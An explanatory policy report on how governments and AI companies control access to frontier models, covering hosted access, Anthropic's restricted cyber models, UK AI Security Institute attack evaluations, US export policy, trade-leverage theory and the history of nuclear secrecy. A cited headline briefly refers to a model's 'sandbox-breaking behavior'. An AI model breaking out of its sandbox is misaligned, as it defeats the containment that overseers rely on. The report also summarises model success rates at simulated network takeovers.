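# Government control over access to frontier AI models

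## What is a frontier AI model, and can one company control who uses it?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, which are programs that take in text, images or computer code and produce text or code in reply. They can now carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies make them, nearly all American, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google. Each company decides how to release its models and to whom. Governments increasingly want a say in that decision. In June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to keep two models from all foreign nationals, and later let access resume.

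A government's ability to restrict access to a frontier AI model depends on how much control companies have over who uses it. If one company can cut off any user, the government needs only that company's compliance, but this achieves little if a rival will sell the same capability a month later.

### Using a model and holding a copy of it

A developer (the company that trains a model and decides on its release) finishes training with a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's output is good, and everything the model can do afterwards depends on them. One version of Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough specialised chips can run the model without asking the developer.

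Customers of the leading American models almost never get the file containing a model's weights. They get hosted access, which means the weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. The customer sends a request over the internet and receives only the answer. Chat windows work this way, and so do APIs, the interfaces through which one company's software sends requests to another's.

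The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of its control over who uses it by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, separates open models from closed ones in its database and divides the open ones into "unrestricted" and "restricted use". The restrictions are licence terms, which may give the developer grounds to sue but don't stop someone in another country from running the model, and the developer can't take back copies that people have downloaded.

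Hosting a model does not give its developer complete control over who can use its capabilities. A customer can collect the model's answers in bulk and train a different model on them, a technique called distillation. The new model is usually weaker, but its owner no longer needs the original developer. A thief who copied the weights from a server would have the whole model.

### What the developer decides

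Every request to a hosted model passes through machines that the developer or its cloud partner runs, so the developer can choose whom to serve and can cut off customers after they have bought access.

For example, Anthropic's newest models are a single underlying model sold under two names, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026). Anyone may use Fable 5.2, while Mythos 5.2 goes to organisations that apply through a verification programme for either cybersecurity or the life sciences.

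A set of filters separates the two. Fable's classifiers, programs that screen traffic for dangerous content, block penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weak points), the writing of exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in) and most biology research. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), a customer whose request is blocked still gets an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic can also adjust how readily the filters block requests. In early testing it recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and said the safeguards were just as robust. The company also has written rules on permitted uses, which it revises from time to time, as it did for cybersecurity in Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025).

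Restricting access by location is a cruder method. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes that companies based in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran could not buy Anthropic's services even before the ownership rule described below. OpenAI doesn't offer its products in China either.

When access to a hosted model ends, customers have no copy left to run. Developers routinely retire old models and give customers some notice. Google Cloud, which resells Anthropic's Fable 5, promises not to retire it before 8 June 2027, but that promise offers little protection against a sudden suspension. Anthropic's launch page for Fable 5 still carries a notice that the company was suspending access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with an apology to customers, and a later notice that both were back.

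### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not intend to sell to the public. The company had found that the model was exceptionally good at discovering and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that it found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

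Anthropic argued that other developers, some of them perhaps less careful, would soon reach the same ability, so the people who maintain important software should get a chance to repair it before the model was widely released. The company therefore gave access to organisations whose software many others rely on. It named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but didn't name them. All access was hosted, through Anthropic's API or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage.

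On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It stated the admission criteria more exactly than in its earlier announcement. A successful attack on an organisation's code had to be potentially catastrophic, and the organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. For most of the new organisations, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company had consulted the US government for several weeks beforehand, but it described the selection as its own. Neither announcement describes a way for rejected organisations to appeal.

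Epoch AI reports that sceptics think Anthropic was exaggerating, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and its launch led to no catastrophe. This argument is weaker than it may seem, because we would also expect no catastrophe if defenders had used their head start or if OpenAI's filters had held. Some independent evidence suggests that AI was finding flaws at scale. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson finds that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. But a count of disclosures can't show whether it mattered that outsiders had to wait for access.

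On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for general release of such a model. Later that month it launched Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. On 6 October it replaced Glasswing with a verification programme that had three access tiers and was open to applications from security teams. By November, Help Net Security reports, any Claude Enterprise customer could use Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's code-scanning product without joining the programme. For code scanning at least, access had widened in seven months from about 50 organisations to anyone with an enterprise subscription.

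### A rule about owners

Anthropic used Glasswing to give a few users access to a model that it withheld from everyone else. Seven months earlier, the company had barred a class of customers from buying any of its products.

Anthropic's terms of service already barred use from certain countries, but the restriction was based on the customer's location, and Chinese companies kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), dated 4 September, changed the test to ownership. The rule bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported jurisdiction such as China, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. For example, a Singapore software firm would pass the old test but fail the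 new one if it belonged mostly to an Irish holding company wholly owned by a group in Beijing.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rule. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their managers would prefer. A subsidiary could use Claude to build applications that end up serving the military, or use its answers to train a competing model. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites the Financial Times in naming ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies that the rule might affect.

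Anthropic's rule was new in that it reached beyond China's borders, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) also notes. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) calls it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, but that can't be quite right, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was serving customers inside China anyway.

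The rule has the same aim as an export control, and Anthropic has lobbied for strong export controls, but the rule is a clause in a private contract. Anthropic wrote it, can drop it, and has to find out for itself who owns its customers. The rule doesn't bind other suppliers, so a Singapore firm that lost access to Claude in September 2025 could still look for a replacement. How much the loss hurt the firm depended on whether another supplier had a model as good.

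### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI tracks the state of the art with its Capabilities Index, which combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score per model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had the highest score for about a year. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a finding by Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4, and the middle of 2026. The median model held the lead for about seven weeks.

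Those are changes of model, though, and the new leader often comes from the same company as the old one. In Epoch AI's list of record-setters, for example, OpenAI's o1 replaces OpenAI's o1-mini. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes from one company to another since GPT-4, though its count runs somewhat later than Lee's. That is one change every two to three months since GPT-4 lost the lead, which is probably the better estimate of how long a company stays ahead.

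Even this may overstate how decisive the changes were. ProPakistani reports that Fable 5 scored 161 when it took first place in June 2026, against 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from about 156 to 167, so a one-point lead is effectively a tie. Scores also shift slightly whenever Epoch adds data, and Epoch warns that developers can tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Much of the turnover therefore comes from several companies being nearly level.

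A more important limitation for questions of access is that the index can miss models few people can run, because Epoch can only score models with enough public test results. Anthropic had Mythos Preview by early April, yet no Anthropic model led the index until Fable 5 in June. A company that kept its best model to itself could be well ahead for months without the index showing it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, often before release, provides a more direct comparison for Mythos Preview. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by 14 April (Willison 2026), reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding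 in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, sixteen days after the Glasswing announcement. On 30 April, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's first result. By then AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulated attack that no earlier model had completed.

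Anthropic's renewed lead on the 32-step attack could be luck. If two models both had a true success rate of 45% and made ten attempts each, their results would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The second attack is better evidence of Anthropic's lead. AISI declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, because the simulated networks had no active defenders, the models started with access to the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The announcement dates also don't show when each company first had the ability. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April, and OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 for some time before it went on sale.

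The comparison supports the conclusion that within weeks a second company, OpenAI, had roughly the same ability in a model it was selling. OpenAI's customers could not necessarily use that ability, since a developer may filter the version it sells. On 2 June, Anthropic expected "many other AI companies" to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. That is a longer period, but Anthropic was forecasting when such models would be common, and one capable rival is enough to end exclusive control.

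### Open weights and the American share

A rival that hosts its own model can still refuse customers, but no company can refuse access to a model whose weights are openly available. Companies acting together could therefore keep a capability from someone for roughly as long as the best open model lags behind the best closed one.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged the leading model by four months on average between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. If the open-weight model must instead score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with, the average lag grows to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5 (150.0),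 which was then eight months old, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months old.

Both figures are probably too low. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that the leading companies sometimes hold back their best models. The gap may also be widening slightly, since Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The index covers general ability, so an open-weight model that is four months behind overall may be more or less than four months behind at attacking networks.

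Taken together, though, the leading American companies have stayed ahead. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap ranging from four months to 14. The leaders of mid-2026, GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5, were also American. First place has changed hands every few months, and no single developer has kept sole control of a given capability for long, but frontier development has remained concentrated in a few American companies.

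That gives the US government leverage that Anthropic doesn't have on its own. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman compares it to China's leverage over magnets or Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz. A customer turned away by Anthropic can often find a comparable model at OpenAI or Google within weeks. If all three companies refuse, the customer is left with an open-weight or Chinese model that is four to seven months behind on average, according to Epoch.

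## Why would a government secure a model or restrict access to it?

Even if a government can make every leading developer turn a customer away, whether doing so is worth the drawbacks depends on what it is trying to achieve. "National security" covers at least four different aims, and a measure that serves one may do nothing for the others.

### Theft, denial, first use and misuse

One aim is to prevent theft. A thief can run a stolen copy without the developer's filters and monitoring. Protecting the weights is mostly ordinary security work, such as vetting staff and limiting how much data can leave the servers.

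A government that wants to keep a model from a rival state must secure it and also stop that state from paying to use it. Otherwise, the rival's engineers could use the model to look for flaws in foreign networks or train their own model on its answers. For the United States, the main rival is China.

A government may also want first use of a model for its own defence, a head start like the one Project Glasswing gave its partners. A June 2026 executive order from President Trump seems to have this aim. According to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, the order sets up a voluntary scheme in which the National Security Agency (NSA) assesses whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". If they do, the developer gives the government access for 30 days before releasing the model even to "trusted partners", organisations that the developer and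 the government choose together. The original plan was for 90 days of access.

The remaining aim is to prevent anyone from misusing the model. An American gang that shuts down a hospital's computers does as much harm as a foreign one, so what users do with the model matters here, not where they come from.

The usual measures serve these aims unevenly:

| Measure | Theft | Denial to rivals | First use in defence | Misuse by anyone |
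|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter security around the weights | Main purpose | Necessary, but a rival could still buy hosted access | Protects the head start | Keeps thieves from running the model without filters |
| Barring foreign nationals | Helps only if it covers staff | Main purpose | Shuts out allied defenders | Partial, since domestic criminals keep access |
| Early government access | No help | No help by itself | Main purpose | Some, if officials find problems before release |
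| Release to trusted partners only | Little help | Works while the restriction lasts | Gives private defenders a head start too | Works while the restriction lasts |
| Filters on dangerous requests | No help, since a thief needn't run them | Covers only the filtered abilities | No help | Main purpose |

Barring foreign nationals, as the United States did in June 2026, is best suited to denial. It is a crude guard against misuse, because it locks out a Dutch hospital's security team but leaves an American criminal with a working account. It also hinders defence, because American computers run a lot of software that people in other countries maintain, and those people can't use the model to repair it.

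Giving an intelligence agency early access creates a different conflict. The NSA spies on foreign networks and protects American ones. If it finds a flaw in a widely used program, it can keep the flaw secret and use it against someone, or it can tell the maker. The maker will then repair the flaw for everyone, and the NSA will soon be unable to use it.

Security may not be the only motive. Just Security argues that the leading companies have good reason to join a voluntary scheme because they get to help write the rules on who receives the best models, while smaller competitors stay outside. A column in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, says that most trade restrictions that governments have recently justified on security grounds were really protectionism. The columnist thinks AI might be different, because Chinese officials have reportedly discussed banning exports of China's best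 models, even though cheap models had been extending the country's economic power. That would be suggestive evidence at most, since the Chinese government could also want to keep a commercial advantage at home.

### Influence over a customer who can't easily leave

Besides denying a technology to rivals, a government can use its control over that technology to influence the countries it still supplies. The economist Albert Hirschman explained how this works in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a book shaped by Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours.

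Hirschman distinguished two ways trade adds to a state's power. In the "supply effect", which Barry Eichengreen summarises in an article on interest.co.nz, a state uses trade to stockpile resources and shift its dealings toward reliable partners. In the "influence effect", a partner comes to need the trade, and the state gains power because it could stop trading, though it may never have to make that threat openly.

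The state gains more influence when the partner benefits more from the trade and when replacing it would be slower and more painful. It also gains influence when groups inside the partner country live off the trade, because they will press their government to stay on good terms with the supplier. The relationship has to be lopsided too, because a threat to stop the trade isn't very credible if stopping would hurt the supplier just as badly.

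If Anthropic alone cut off a Portuguese software company that had built its product on Claude, the company's main difficulty would be rewriting and retesting its software for another American model. If the US government made every American developer refuse to serve the company, it would have to settle for a weaker model. A weaker model is good enough for many uses, so the US government has the most influence over customers who need the newest one, such as a security team facing attackers who already have it.

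Hirschman's theory also implies that a government gives up influence over a country by denying it access. The United States gains influence over Portugal by supplying it, but refusing to supply China brings almost none, since the United States cannot threaten to take away a service China does not have. Each time a government does cut off access, it also gives customers a reason to depend on it less.

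In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978, online 2009), Hirschman criticised his earlier work for stopping at the imbalance between dependent and dominant countries. A dependent country thinks about its dependence far more than the dominant country does, so it may work harder to escape than the dominant country works to keep it dependent.

### Watching a network and cutting someone off from it

Hirschman focused mainly on trade between pairs of countries. In *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman looked at what happens when much of the world depends on the same few intermediaries. Businesses tend to join whichever network others already use, so traffic concentrates in a few hubs. A state with authority over these hubs can use them as weapons, even though nobody designed them for that. It can watch what passes through them (the paper's "panopticon effect") or shut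 others out (its "chokepoint effect").

Both powers require a network with hubs that are hard to avoid. The state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over those hubs, and states that share them have to cooperate. The state also needs domestic institutions that can give the relevant order. It may have the institutions to watch the network but not those to cut others off from it.

Farrell and Newman's two cases, SWIFT and the internet, show the difference between monitoring a network and cutting others off from it. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels, carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 it served about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries. When they agreed, the United States and its European allies could both read the messages and exclude a country's banks. On the internet, the United States could compel American technology companies to hand over data about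 foreigners, but it had no comparable legal power to order them to cut other countries off. Several administrations also thought that an open internet served American interests better.

Frontier AI easily meets the jurisdiction condition because nearly all the leading developers are American. As for institutions, the executive branch got a company to comply in June 2026, but that doesn't establish that it has a secure legal power to do so.

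AI is the weakest fit for the condition that hubs be hard to avoid. SWIFT becomes more useful with every bank that joins, so a bank that leaves alone loses its connection to the rest. A model's answers are about as useful to a company whether or not other companies use the same model, so the company can switch on its own to a somewhat worse model, which is much better than having no connection at all. Farrell and Newman expect little coercive power in the oil market because it has too many suppliers for a single point of control. AI falls somewhere between oil and SWIFT because its few suppliers are under one government but its customers are only weakly tied to them.

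Misuse is easier to monitor when a model runs on its developer's servers. The developer can see that an account is probing a power company's network, and a government with the right legal authority could demand the records. This monitoring is not possible when someone runs an open-weight model on their own machines. If a customer is cut off and switches to an open-weight model, the government may no longer be able to see what they do. It therefore sometimes has a reason to leave a suspicious account open, at least for a while.

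Farrell and Newman also warn that using these powers weakens them. When the United States excluded the Chinese company ZTE from global supply chains, the Chinese government appears to have seriously reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. They think allies could do more damage by leaving than adversaries could, because European countries already control some of the hubs or could credibly build substitutes. They were writing about finance, where Europe hosts SWIFT. Europe has no frontier AI developer in a comparable position, so the threat to leave is weaker in AI for now.

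### The case for spreading access

The American government also has a policy of getting as many countries as possible to use its AI. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which created the American AI Exports Program. The "stack" is everything a buyer needs to use AI: chips and data centres, data systems, models, security, and applications for fields such as health care. One stated goal is to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries".

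Groups of companies put together a package and apply to the Commerce Department. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and insurance against political risk. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* describes the criteria. A package normally passes the test for American content if at least 51% of the value of its hardware is American. Foreign companies may take part unless they are in China or under Chinese ownership or control. An application is stronger if it targets a market where buyers are choosing between American and Chinese technology.

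One argument for selling models abroad is that foreign customers help pay for the next generation, and if American companies turn them away, some of that money goes to competitors. RANE, a risk-analysis firm, argues that the administration's limits on releases and exports threaten to slow American innovation and let Chinese companies win in foreign markets. The U.S. Department of Commerce also cites jobs at home and the hope that the world will build its AI infrastructure on "American technology, standards, and values". If a country's hospitals and ministries build their systems around American models, later suppliers have to fit in with those systems, which makes the American supplier, in Hirschman's terms, painful to replace.

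Allied security is another reason. An attacker who breaks into a German bank or a Japanese port can hurt American companies that rely on it. Allied engineers with good models also find flaws in software that Americans use.

Spreading access also creates a security risk. If a developer puts a model's weights in a data centre abroad, thieves have another place to steal them from. Applicants have to explain who will own and operate the data centres and how they will secure the models. Serving foreign customers from American servers avoids this risk, but makes it easier to cut those customers off, which worries them.

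### Did the June restriction undercut the export programme?

The June order to Anthropic came while companies were still preparing their applications to the programme. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Kerry (2026) argues that the administration had badly damaged its own strategy. According to Kerry, a country can't sell the full stack while withholding the best models from every foreigner, or build an alliance around its technology while treating allies as adversaries.

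Cameron Kerry had seen something similar as acting secretary of commerce in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance. President Obama reassured Americans that the PRISM programme did not apply to US citizens, but this alarmed people in other countries. European customers looked for other suppliers, and Angela Merkel called for a "European internet". The Obama administration declassified documents and added safeguards, but the distrust lasted. The EU's highest court has twice struck down the arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

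The parallel is good evidence that a security decision can do lasting commercial damage, and that officials who think only about security will miss it, but it is weaker evidence that customers will leave. Europe was still trying to reduce its dependence on American technology companies thirteen years after Snowden, which suggests that customers can distrust a supplier and still depend on it for years. Kerry also cites 46 countries putting public money into some 135 sovereign AI projects, which aim to provide AI that doesn't depend on another state's permission. Many of these projects must have been under way before June, so they are evidence that demand for independence already existed, but they don't measure how much the cut-off increased it.

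The programme continued and had received 78 applications by early July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that the Commerce Department had picked 33 groups by November, and that the programme had a new name in which SI stands for "Super Intelligence". These figures do little to address Kerry's worry about buyers, because the applicants are sellers. Deals that companies would make anyway would also not be gains from the programme. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration not to approve such deals and to use the programme as a tool of statecraft.

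A stronger defence of the restriction is that officials knew little about what the models could do. If they had reason to think a model might enable a disastrous attack and needed a few weeks to find out, they could justify restricting access in the meantime because they could restore it later but could not undo an attack. Anthropic had made a similar judgement in April, when it kept Mythos Preview from the public. The export programme had also never guaranteed foreigners access to every model. Order 14320 requires applicants to comply with export controls, and the administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, refers to deals that "meet U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". Foreign buyers could still buy chips, cloud services and older models during the review.

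This is a good argument for a pause, but a weaker one for a pause that applied only to foreigners. If officials feared misuse by anyone, they needed to restrict dangerous users in the United States as well. If they feared China, they could have let allies keep access. Business Standard's columnist adds that the order was impossible to carry out as written, since many of the people working on the models at Anthropic are not American, and that it amounted to telling the company to switch the models off. The columnist also points out that a restriction works only if the companies comply, the technology doesn't leak, and nobody else can copy it.

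### When does restriction pay?

The disagreement between Kerry and a defender of the order is partly about quantities, and a small example makes it easier to see which ones matter. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that denying a model to a rival is worth 10 units a month to the restricting state for as long as its lead lasts. Suppose also that the restriction drives some foreign customers away, and that their absence costs the state 2 units a month for 36 months, or 72 units in total. For a lead of L months:

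net gain = 10 × L − 2 × 36

With a 4-month lead, the state gains 40 units and loses 72, so it is 32 worse off. With a 12-month lead, it gains 120 and loses the same 72, so it is 48 better off. It breaks even with a lead of 7.2 months (72 ÷ 10).

The benefit lasts until a rival catches up, and the cost continues until customers return. If customers came back after a year, the cost would be only 24 units, and the state would break even if the rival took 2.4 months to catch up. The average lags that Epoch AI measured, about four months for open-weight models and seven for Chinese ones, are both below the earlier break-even point of 7.2 months. But the monthly benefit of 10 and monthly cost of 2 are made up, so this comparison is not evidence of whether the June restriction was worthwhile.

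The example also assumes that the government restricts access throughout its lead. If it ends the restriction after two weeks, it gains about 5 units but may still lose much of the 72, because customers have learned that it is willing to cut them off, and restoring access doesn't undo that. On these assumptions, a short restriction can be worse than a long one.

This calculation omits several other factors. Denying a rival access may be worth more in some months than in others, and leaks would reduce its value. The money that departing customers spend elsewhere could help a competitor catch up sooner and shorten the next lead. The rival might retaliate. The calculation also doesn't count the attacks that allied defenders fail to stop because they have lost the use of the model.

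The most important omission is a single catastrophic misuse. Suppose someone could use the model to cause a disaster with losses of 10,000 units, another invented number. The 4-month restriction that lost 32 units would break even if it lowered the chance of that disaster by 0.32 percentage points. Nobody can estimate that change in probability so precisely, so two reasonable officials could agree on everything else and still reach opposite conclusions.

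A restriction has to lower the chance of a disaster, not just postpone it. If attackers can get an equally capable model four months later, the delay helps only to the extent that defenders spend those months fixing the flaws the attackers would have used. To do that, defenders, including those abroad, need access to the model.

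## What happened when the United States kept nuclear technology to itself?

At the end of the Second World War, only the United States had the atomic bomb. At first it refused to share the technology with anyone, including Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. Later it supplied reactors and fuel to countries that accepted inspections, and in 1974 it stopped taking new orders for the fuel.

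A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms can split in a very fast chain reaction. One kind, uranium-235, makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium, so engineers must raise its share in large plants, a process called enrichment. Most power reactors also run on enriched uranium, but its share of uranium-235 is far too low for a bomb. The other main kind, plutonium, forms inside reactors.

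### Congress shuts out Britain

British scientists worked on the bomb with the Americans under the U.S. and UK governments' *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Roosevelt and Churchill promised "full and effective interchange" between scientists working on the same problems, but left the sharing of information about designing and running large plants to case-by-case arrangements. Each country also promised not to give third parties information about the project without the other's consent. Because the Americans were paying for most of the plants, Churchill let the President decide what commercial benefit Britain would get after the war.

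In August 1946 the US Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act. It set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all fissile material in the country, including any that private researchers later produced. The Act also made nuclear information secret by default. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power, except what the Commission decided was safe to publish. On the usual reading, a physicist who worked out a better reactor design at home held restricted data even if no official had ever seen it. Anyone who passed on such data to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

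The Act also barred exchanging information with other nations about industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. An international agreement could override the Act only if it came later and was approved by Congress or, for a treaty, the Senate. The Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt and Churchill had signed in secret in 1943, met neither condition.

Sharing had stalled even before the Act passed, according to *Background information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by Arneson, a State Department official. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Britain then announced that it would build reactors to make plutonium, and American officials doubted that they should help put reactors in a country so exposed to attack. Truman told the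 British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that he had understood the memorandum's phrase to cover basic science but not plant designs. Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated readily on the uranium ore they needed but much less on the knowledge Britain needed.

Uranium ore gave Britain some leverage. From July 1946 Britain and the United States split new supplies equally, so ore piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened talks in late 1947, and in January 1948 it secured most of the ore in exchange for sharing information in nine areas, including health and safety and the detection of distant nuclear explosions, but not weapon design.

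Britain decided to build its own bomb. The UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2022) dates the formal decision to 8 January 1947, when a special committee of ministers held its only meeting. Britain could not afford the programme, and the ministers in charge of spending were not at the meeting. NATO did not yet exist, and Gowing's official history of the project, *Independence and Deterrence*, concluded that Britain could be sure of having an atomic deterrent only if it made its own.

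The British programme began before the Act. According to Brown, British officials had contingency plans for producing plutonium as early as September 1945. According to a British Academy chronology, ministers approved a reactor to produce it that December, more than seven months before the Act became law. Britain probably wanted a bomb anyway, but the Act removed the alternative of relying on a joint programme.

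### Did the bomb win back American help?

Britain tested its first atomic bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952. For more than five years afterwards, the United States refused to share weapon designs. Congress replaced the 1946 Act with a looser one in 1954, and the two countries signed a military agreement in 1955. But the British defence minister told Parliament that American law still kept the design and manufacture of weapons out of the agreement (Hansard, 1956). Congress changed the law on 2 July 1958, and the two governments signed a new agreement the next day.

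The wording of the new law suggests that Britain's own programme mattered. Under the amendment, which survives in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, the President may share data on weapon design only with a nation that "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons" and contributes materially to mutual defence. The UK Government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958), the text of the agreement, repeats the phrase "substantial progress". Canada, the third wartime partner, had not built a bomb, so it could not qualify.

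However, Congress may have already decided to help Britain when it chose a phrase that described Britain and kept other countries out. The timing of the change also had more to do with the Soviet Union than with British progress. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. Later that month President Eisenhower, who thought the 1946 Act had been a mistake, met the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and promised to ask Congress to amend the law.

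Britain first tested a hydrogen bomb successfully about two weeks after that promise, on 8 November according to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*. The test therefore can't have prompted the promise, though it may have helped to persuade Congress. Lowry (2018) writes that worries about leaks from Britain seemed less important once the Soviet Union was apparently ahead and Britain had its own hydrogen bomb.

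France tested a bomb in 1960 but got no agreement comparable to Britain's, so having a bomb was not enough to secure one. Most likely, Britain's nuclear programme made it eligible for American help, and Soviet progress and a sympathetic president determined when that help came.

The 1958 agreement left Britain dependent on the United States. The United States sold it a complete nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine and began sharing weapon designs, but Britain could not pass any of this to a third country without permission. Macmillan told Parliament that American law still prohibited the transfer of complete weapons (Hansard, *United Kingdom and USA Atomic Energy*). According to *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* in the London Review of Books, Britain went on to manufacture American hydrogen bombs as its own, and the United States gained substantial power over British nuclear policy. The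 article's claim that Britain bluffed about its 1957 tests is more controversial.

The United States had kept some influence over Britain even while refusing to help it. Gowing explains in the chapter *Independence Reconsidered* that Britain went on withholding atomic information from Commonwealth and European countries, including its own scientists' discoveries, because it feared losing any chance of renewed collaboration with the United States. This is an exception to the inference from Hirschman that a state gives up influence over a country by denying it access, because an ally that hopes to regain access still has something to lose.

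Excluding Britain did not keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, which tested one in 1949. Soviet spies had already penetrated the wartime project. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, had joined it as a member of the British team. The 1946 Act could not take back the information he had already passed on, though a defender of the Act could say that sharing with Britain had caused the leak.

### The Baruch Plan

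While Congress was still working on the Act, the United States also offered to give up its monopoly. On 14 June 1946, its representative Bernard Baruch told the United Nations that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

Baruch's plan drew on the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which a group of American officials and scientists had written that spring. They doubted that inspectors could catch a state secretly diverting material from its own plants, so they wanted an international authority to control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Inspectors who found a national enrichment plant would then not need to work out what it was for, because no state would be allowed to have one.

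Baruch added that no country could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would hand over its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of existing ones to come first. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

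The order of the steps mattered because either side could lose badly if the scheme collapsed halfway. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union could have opened its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had the only bombs. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States could have destroyed its bombs and then found that the Soviet Union would not let inspectors in.

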